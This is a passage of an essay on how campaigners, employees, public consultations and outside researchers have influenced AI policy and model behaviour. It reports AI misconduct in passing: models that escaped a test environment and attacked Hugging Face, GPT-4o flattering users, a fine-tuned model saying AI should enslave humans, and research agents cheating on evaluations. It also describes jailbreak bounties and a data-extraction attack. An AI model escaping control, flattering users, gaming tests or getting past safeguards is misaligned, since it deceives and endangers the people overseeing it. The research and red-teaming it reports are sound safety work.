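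The advisers held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. In *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, one adviser describes briefing over 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, usually alongside a colleague.

British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also contributed by sending over 10,000 emails, which ControlAI's supporters credit with 5 to 10 of the signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. If each email takes five minutes, volunteers spent 83 to 167 hours per signature. An adviser giving briefings spent about 55, assuming a 1,700-hour working year, so the volunteers took about 1.5 to 3 times as long. Supporters can also combine the two methods by asking their own MP to accept a briefing.

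The best alternative explanation for the signatures is that many parliamentarians already agreed. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, and the statement asked the government to keep that promise, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy. Some politicians had also been worried for years. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, one peer who called for a ban on superintelligence in Britain described a lifelong interest in the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

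The AI incidents disclosed from July 2026 onward can't explain the 125 signatures either, because those had been collected by May. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found similar incidents of its own. These events may explain why Sobel's bill attracted so much attention in September. Results abroad could also help to rule out Labour's manifesto as the explanation for the signatures. One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

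So far the briefings have led to debates and proposals but no law. Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment in March 2026 that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected a similar "kill switch" proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. The government also refused to support Sobel's bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said that bills from individual members rarely become law, and predicted that this one would make little progress after its scheduled second reading on 13 November.

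The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). ControlAI might have contributed to that, but the summer's attacks are enough to explain it. ControlAI's small team very probably changed what Parliament discussed, but there is no good evidence yet that it changed what the government requires of AI companies.

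### Protests and a boycott

PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, relies more on volunteers. About 300 people came to its protest in London in February 2026, its largest until then. If each gave four hours, including travel, the protest took about 1,200 hours, not counting the organisers' time. We can't trace any change in company or government policy to the protest.

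PauseAI's clearest effect was on a parliamentary debate about AI safety in December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). They almost certainly influenced what he said, but he might have held the debate without them. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs can't vote on the subject.

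QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026 as a protest against political donations by OpenAI's president. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from one day to the next. Within days, OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its contract.

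The timing is consistent with the boycott having had an effect, but OpenAI employees, journalists and lawyers were criticising the contract at the same time. There is also no good measure of the boycott's size. The organisers claimed more than a million participants, but they included people who had only pledged to leave or shared a message. Uninstalling the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and a one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many people later came back. Even a million permanent departures would be small compared with the roughly 1.5 billion people who use the leading chatbots each month, according to Computer Weekly.

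A customer who cancels a $20-a-month subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year, so 100,000 cancellations would cost it $24 million a year. To show that the boycott mattered, researchers would need either OpenAI's cancellation figures from before and after it began, compared with those of other chatbots, or internal messages linking the contract changes to lost customers. Without that evidence, the most reasonable conclusion is that QuitGPT may have added to the pressure on OpenAI by an unknown amount.

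### Google's staff and military AI

Employees can threaten to withdraw their labour, which is harder to replace than a subscription. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

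The timing is consistent with employee pressure having caused Google's withdrawal, and there is also strong direct evidence. According to press accounts of the June meeting, the cloud chief told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Employees who signed spent a few minutes and took some risk with their careers, while those who resigned gave up well-paid jobs. The main rival explanation is that the contract was small by Google's standards and therefore easy to drop. This makes the employees' success less impressive, but it doesn't suggest that Google would have withdrawn without them.

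The effect on military AI was much smaller. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The employees changed Google's conduct for about seven years, until the company removed the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025.

A similar letter in 2026 was less successful. The Pentagon had demanded permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees at the two companies had asked their leaders to refuse too. Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon anyway. The government had by then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so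 refusing might have harmed the two companies far more than it harmed Google in 2018.

### One employee who refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Departing employees had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or they risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

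In May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day and said the company would change its documents. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees they were released from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Little besides the report can explain such a quick reversal, because Altman was responding directly to it. It is less certain that Kokotajlo was pivotal. Other former employees were also talking to Piper, and leaked documents contradicted the impression that senior managers had not known about the terms. Two well-known safety researchers had left OpenAI that week, so reporters were already asking questions. Piper might have published a similar article without Kokotajlo, but perhaps later and with a weaker example.

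His refusal was more likely to succeed than most protests because he wanted something specific that OpenAI could do immediately without giving up much. The change let people who knew how OpenAI worked speak to legislators and reporters. This is influence over governance more than over alignment, because the change didn't make any model safer by itself.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a much larger appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The appeal had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

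A thousand signatures looks different as a share of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a count from the first evening, made by Andrew Trask using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

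Many employees may not have seen the letter by then, so the low shares don't mean that everybody else disagreed. The shares are also approximate because they rely on LinkedIn's staff numbers. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their endorsement gave the request more weight in Washington, but it also makes the letter weaker evidence of influence by ordinary employees, who took less risk in signing something their leaders supported.

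Several things the signatories might have wanted happened afterwards. In October, Anthropic presented members of Congress with a draft law that would require testing and independent evaluation. But a spokesperson told The Business Times that the company had been promoting those proposals since June, so the July letter can't have prompted that effort (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). In November, Amodei published an essay calling for measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, but he had supported the letter from the beginning.

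The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed a week before the letter, is the best alternative explanation for the companies' growing caution. The letter also competed for attention with other public appeals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists three from technology leaders in the same five days, including Mark Zuckerberg's argument for making powerful AI widely available. By October, the US government had not taken up the letter's request, and the Trump administration was still rejecting calls for more oversight. The letter showed that concern inside the companies was widespread, but there is no sign yet that it changed policy.

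The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's super PAC donations have a better claim to influence, since he then dropped his planned second donation. Their request that a colleague stop donating was smaller than the one in "Pacing the Frontier", which asked a reluctant government to start a new programme.

### What protects an employee who speaks up

Employees who know about a specific danger may need legal protection more than signatures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

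The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a recruiter who overheard something alarming might not qualify. The employee must also have good reason to believe there is a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This part of the law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, as Kokotajlo did. California's general employment law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.

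The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. British law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety, if they report them to the right person. The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers, though senators of both parties proposed one in 2025. Wiblin thinks such a law could win enough votes in the new Congress to survive a veto. An employee with concerns should consult a lawyer before copying documents or contacting anyone outside the company, because the order of those steps can decide whether the law applies.

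### How California got its law

SB 53 exists largely because an earlier bill, SB 1047, failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required companies spending over $100 million on training a model to test the model for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The attorney general could have sued a company that failed to take reasonable care. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill.

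People without official positions campaigned for and against the bill. Encode, a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded when she was 15, co-sponsored it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in support, and so did Hollywood actors. The start-up investor Y Combinator collected signatures against the bill from more than 100 young companies, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued publicly that it would harm academic research and open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it.

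Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings. At the same time, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a better approach. In their final report in June 2025, they recommended more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 with whistleblower protections, and in July he expanded it to follow the report. Newsom signed it that September.

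The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. It also dropped the broad duty of care. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

Wiener's first bill can be linked clearly to his second. Newsom announced the expert group in response to SB 1047, and the text of SB 53 changed after the group reported. California is home to most of the companies, so it probably would have regulated frontier AI at some point without Wiener. His main effect was on when it did so and what the law said. The work took him and his staff about 20 months.

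Encode's contribution is harder to separate from other people's, but it was large for the organisation's size. Encode had about three full-time staff in 2025, when OpenAI served a subpoena on its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, demanding his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, while Calvin called it intimidation. The subpoena suggests that OpenAI took the group seriously, but not how many votes Encode changed. The influence of individual letter-writers is even harder to judge, because Newsom heard from thousands of people who wanted opposite things.

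### The weakening of New York's bill

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state senate. The version that passed in June would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it, and in December she proposed replacing most of it with text based on SB 53.

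| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor in December |
|---|---|---|
| Release of models with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The final version also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It is stricter in some respects than California's SB 53, which normally allows 15 days to report an incident.

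Technology companies and investors had lobbied Hochul to weaken or veto the bill, but their lobbying may not explain the changes. Hochul had her own reason to copy California, because companies could then follow one set of rules in both states. The president's executive order against state AI laws, issued days before she signed, may also have made her want a law that would be easier to defend. Records of which changes each lobbyist requested would help to separate these explanations.

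More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul that December, asking her to sign the original bill without changes. They failed to keep the wording unchanged. They may have helped prevent a veto, but any such effect was probably small because she was already negotiating a version she could accept. The two sponsors have a much stronger claim to have influenced the outcome, since New York probably would not have passed a frontier AI law in 2025 without them. Bores's work on the law later led a super PAC to spend millions against him in his race for Congress.

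### The campaigns that leave no record

These cases are not a fair sample. American state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and hardly any are as well known as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Employees who object in a meeting and lose the argument rarely write about it, and failed campaigns often disband before anyone evaluates them.

Luck alone can make campaigns look effective. Suppose that 100 groups each ask for a different policy, and each policy has a 10% chance of being adopted this year whatever the groups do. About ten groups will get what they asked for without having any effect. If those ten publish reports and the other 90 don't, a reader will find ten apparent successes and no failures.

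lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, deliberately choosing well-known and fairly successful ones. The comparison is therefore a demanding test of how quickly ControlAI gained signatures, but it can't show how often a new campaign with three advisers succeeds, because nobody counted the campaigns that failed. Such a count would be possible if groups registered their aims and expected results at the start, as medical researchers register trials before they know the outcome.

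Accounts of successful campaigns can also leave out other causes. Computer Weekly describes Sidewalk Labs, a plan by Google's sister company for a high-tech district in Toronto, as abandoned after public opposition. Residents campaigned against it for years and forced the company to reduce its plans. But when the company withdrew in May 2020, it blamed economic uncertainty from the pandemic. The opposition and the pandemic may both have been necessary to end the project.

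### Work for people without technical training

Someone without the technical training to build or test an AI model could have done much of the work in these cases, such as briefing MPs, drafting an amendment, organising a march, investigating OpenAI's contracts or running Encode's campaign. Wiener is a lawyer, and Kokotajlo had studied philosophy. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*), is a career politician. Bores, who has a degree in computer science, is an exception among the leading figures.

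Most of these people had an advantage that ordinary citizens lack, such as a seat in a legislature, inside knowledge or a salary for campaigning full time. The parents, marchers and email-writers had none of these, and the evidence for their influence is the weakest. The two PauseAI helpers come closest to a position between these two groups, because they offered useful work to an MP who was already preparing to speak. A volunteer could do the same by finding a legislator who has asked questions about AI and offering them research on a specific bill.

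Working for a campaign for a year would be a larger commitment. It would add most where nobody else would have done the work, such as in a state or country where legislators have had no briefings about AI. The effort may still fail, as many do.

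## Trials of public and outside input into how models behave

Most of these campaigns tried to influence governance. Outsiders have a harder time influencing alignment, because only a developer can retrain its own model. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. People outside the companies also find faults in models and test fixes.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

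The most complete trial is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle from the list. The developer then trains the model to give more answers like the chosen ones, so a different list should produce a model that behaves differently.

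Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they drew up a list from public input:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants normally had to cast 30 votes before adding one.
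3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as reporting crimes. That left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
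5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group something close to a veto. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one has 83% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

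*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on alignment and legal theory, welcomes the trial but calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because the scoring protects a minority that votes differently enough for the software to detect it. A minority scattered across both groups could still be outvoted.

Each participant had a lot of influence over the list. The remaining statements averaged at most about 140 votes each, with perhaps 45 from the smaller group. One more vote could move that group's share by about two percentage points, enough to decide whether a statement near the cut-off qualified. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably near the cut-off. But nobody could volunteer, because the survey company chose the participants.

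### How the model changed, and what Anthropic kept

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more, and it more often described good behaviour than banned bad behaviour.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
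|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings are based on how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The 22-point gap was only just statistically significant, and it means that raters would choose Anthropic's version about 53 times in 100.

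When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model was slightly less representative of Americans in each political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Public input therefore changed a model's behaviour with little loss of ability. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) investigated this and found that models trained this way follow prohibitions better than positive instructions. More than half of the public's principles were positive, so the model may have followed many of them poorly.

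Anthropic never released the public's model, but it wrote in the documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research. This is unusually good evidence of influence because the company itself named the source. If a participant wrote the original statement, then a sentence from someone with no special position was used to train a model used by millions. Still, Anthropic chose which principle to take, and in January 2026 it replaced the whole list with a much longer document, on which it had consulted outside experts.

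### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team, led by Andrew Konya, had Americans develop guidelines for how AI assistants should discuss medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% of the public supported the resulting guidelines. The team estimated that its process could consult 1,500 people in two weeks for about $10,000, so cost does not prevent large companies from consulting the public.

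OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, according to OODA Loop. The team focused mainly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes by February 2025.

A larger exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and found that the model's rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time.

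That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings would agree half the time if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time. OpenAI also cautions that the ranking model had been trained on human preferences, which could have influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes three outcomes:

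| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified that the model may write it |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Kept the restrictions, citing the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off, pending more research |

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. Seven weeks later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company missed that date. OpenAI's plans had briefly matched what most participants wanted, but the survey probably had little to do with the announcement, because the company had been considering the change since 2024 and had commercial reasons for it.

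According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send comments, and OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback. An accepted change may take time to affect a model, because training can lag behind the document.

### A 2026 successor

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset built from the same participants' reasons for liking or disliking answers. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, the full version had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For example, one prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and some participants wanted both sides of the argument while others wanted a clear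 position.

A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which makes it easier to use but favours the most common views. To test both versions, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Developers could use these criteria to train or test models, but OpenAI did not promise to do so and says the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own. At other developers, outsiders often have no document to try to change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed description of intended behaviour for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

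### Advice without authority

The objection that companies alone decide what to do with public input resembles an older criticism of consultation. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as "tokenism" when nothing guaranteed that officials would act on it. All of the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description.

A formal vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals. The vote needed roughly 300 million participants to be binding, so Facebook was able to abolish the voting system anyway. Hedden allowed for this kind of case, in which whoever runs a system sets the threshold out of reach.

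Governments can give participants more authority. Taiwan's digital ministry has held several "alignment assemblies", the Collective Intelligence Project's name for public deliberations on AI. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, then brought about 450 people together online to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. That July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. Taiwan's government wanted to act against fraud anyway, but a legislature could turn the participants' advice into a duty for companies.

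Public advice can affect a model even when it isn't binding, as the disability principle in Claude 3 shows. Companies could also make advice harder to ignore, while keeping the final decision, by promising in advance to answer every proposal that reaches a certain level of support and to publish their reasons for any rejection. OpenAI partly did this by publishing its survey data and explaining two of its refusals. People invited to a consultation can ask for such a promise before taking part.

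### Whether untrained opinion gets too much weight

Other critics worry that companies might listen to the public too much. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged one conversation at a time, without considering what would happen if the model gave millions of people the same kind of answer. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive political message written for one voter but object to a campaign producing ten million of them.

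In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that one probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Users' ratings had therefore probably helped to make the model worse, and their public complaints led OpenAI to undo the change.

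Untrained opinion would still shape models if the public were excluded, because developers also train them on the preferences of paid crowdworkers, most of whom have no special knowledge of ethics or safety. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution has an advantage over crowdworkers' opaque choices because people can read and debate its principles.

The public and experts can also divide the work, as Dewey's example of the shoe and the shoemaker suggests. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public chose the goals for a model's answers to questions about mental health, and experts wrote the rules for reaching them. A participant could say that a chatbot should help a distressed person find support, even if the participant didn't know which words might make the distress worse. This arrangement answers much of the objection about expertise, though experts still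 have some power over the goals through the rules they choose.

### Research and training outside the companies

Outsiders can influence alignment more directly by doing technical research. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the frontier developers, used OpenAI's public service for customising models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Within four months, OpenAI researchers traced the effect to patterns inside the model and found that training it on a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect.

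The outsiders clearly influenced what OpenAI studied. It is less clear whether the discovery changed how the company trains the models it releases, because developers publish few details about training.

Several programmes train newcomers for this work and report encouraging results. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, surveyed alumni of its early cohorts in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, but more than a third of those were doing so independently, which often means relying on short-term grants. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, reported in the same year that 37% of participants in its 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety, up from 5%.

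Neither figure measures how much the programme achieved. Applicants are already trying to enter the field, MATS accepts only a small share of them, and successful alumni may be more likely to answer a survey. A better test would compare the last applicants a programme accepted with the first ones it rejected. If both groups found work at similar rates, the programme would mainly be selecting people who would have succeeded anyway. An applicant can ask a programme whether it has made this comparison and what share of its alumni have salaried jobs.

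### Reporting flaws

Reporting a flaw takes less commitment than a research career. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

Some developers also pay people to find flaws. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held about 300,000 conversations with the model. Four of them passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The failed attempts also helped the company judge how strong the safeguard was.

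At a hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute's safety programme reviewed their reports and paid for those that showed a need to correct the model's documentation. Better documentation can help people avoid misusing a model, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

There is no reliable public figure for the share of reported flaws that developers fix. Developers are probably more likely to fix a flaw if the report includes the exact prompts, how often the problem occurs and who could be hurt. Testing safeguards can break a company's terms of use, so people should read its disclosure policy first.

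### Automated competition for newcomers

AI systems can now do some of the technical work that newcomers hope to do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the results to improve their next attempts.

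For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If every method were equally good and scores differed only through random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four human ideas about 1.0. With a standard deviation of three percentage points, luck alone would put the agents about five points ahead.

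The size of Claude's lead over human proposals on deception depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score in one run, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer to Claude's result than the average human proposal did.

The study covered only problems that existing tests can measure, and the tests could miss side effects. On five of the ten problems, the chosen method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points, a drop small enough to pass the researchers' check. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score.

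For newcomers, the result probably lowers the value of a common kind of first project, trying another fix for a known flaw that has a public test. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Because so few people do technical safety research, the agents could greatly increase the number of fixes tried, but they could also make entry-level jobs harder to find.

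It also gives outsiders a cheap tool, since Anthropic has published the software. Running five agents for 48 hours, the longest run in the main experiments, would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting computers to train the models. The study came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers. The program also produced an earlier system for automatically repairing safety failures, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026).

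The agents still depended on people to decide what to measure and to check that the tests measured it. They could not work on flaws that were too new or rare to have a test. Someone with knowledge of another field may be well placed to create the missing tests. For instance, a nurse who notices that a chatbot is overconfident about drug doses could collect 50 examples with correct answers and publish them as a test for researchers to use.

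## What earlier technologies show

A nurse who collects a chatbot's mistakes would be gathering evidence about a technology, as parents in St. Louis did when they sent scientists their children's teeth to help make the case against nuclear testing. Campaigners often cite the St. Louis effort, along with later movements over nuclear weapons, data privacy and online safety, as proof that ordinary people can restrain a powerful technology. Each movement got some of what it wanted, though usually less than its admirers claim. The movement for gun control after the Parkland school shooting got much less from Congress, and comparing it with the others helps to show what advantages they had.

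### Baby teeth and the test ban

American and Soviet bomb tests in the 1950s spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium. In December 1958 a group of scientists and other residents, the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, began asking local parents for baby teeth. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) reports that families sent more than 250,000 teeth, and claims that the study ultimately persuaded President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

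President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing began in October 1958, before the survey did, and the survey's first results came out in 1961. The survey therefore can't have contributed to the halt, although the Missouri Encyclopedia, which dates the halt to 1959, suggests that it probably did. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports the survey's best-known finding, that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That finding can't have influenced the treaty either, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their teeth until about 1969.

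There is better evidence that earlier results reached policymakers. Reiss's husband, Eric, presented findings to a Senate committee two months before the signing, according to The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that the researchers also sent results to Kennedy's science adviser. In a speech that July, Kennedy warned of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page says he cited the survey, but the quoted passage doesn't mention it.

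PeaceVoice also acknowledges that Kennedy was already seeking a ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given him and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev another strong reason to agree. The survey may have helped most with the Senate, but senators approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than it needed, so the survey was probably not pivotal.

The case that the wider protest against nuclear testing influenced policy is stronger. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, a review of his own research, the political scientist Knopf (2018) concludes that American and foreign protests led Eisenhower's government to make a halt to testing its top priority in arms talks. Eisenhower himself had preferred other proposals.

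After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within about four years. But testing continued underground, and the United States exploded more bombs after the treaty than before. The treaty greatly reduced the harm that had alarmed parents but didn't stop the arms race.

### The nuclear freeze

By the late 1970s, American peace groups were asking their government to stop producing nuclear weapons. In December 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Her main contribution was extending the demand to the Soviet Union.

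In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how quickly the idea of a freeze spread. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot before the movement's leaders felt ready, and won in 59 of 62 towns in November 1980. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze and nine approved it. More than 18 million people voted on it that year, and 60% were in favour, according to Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication.

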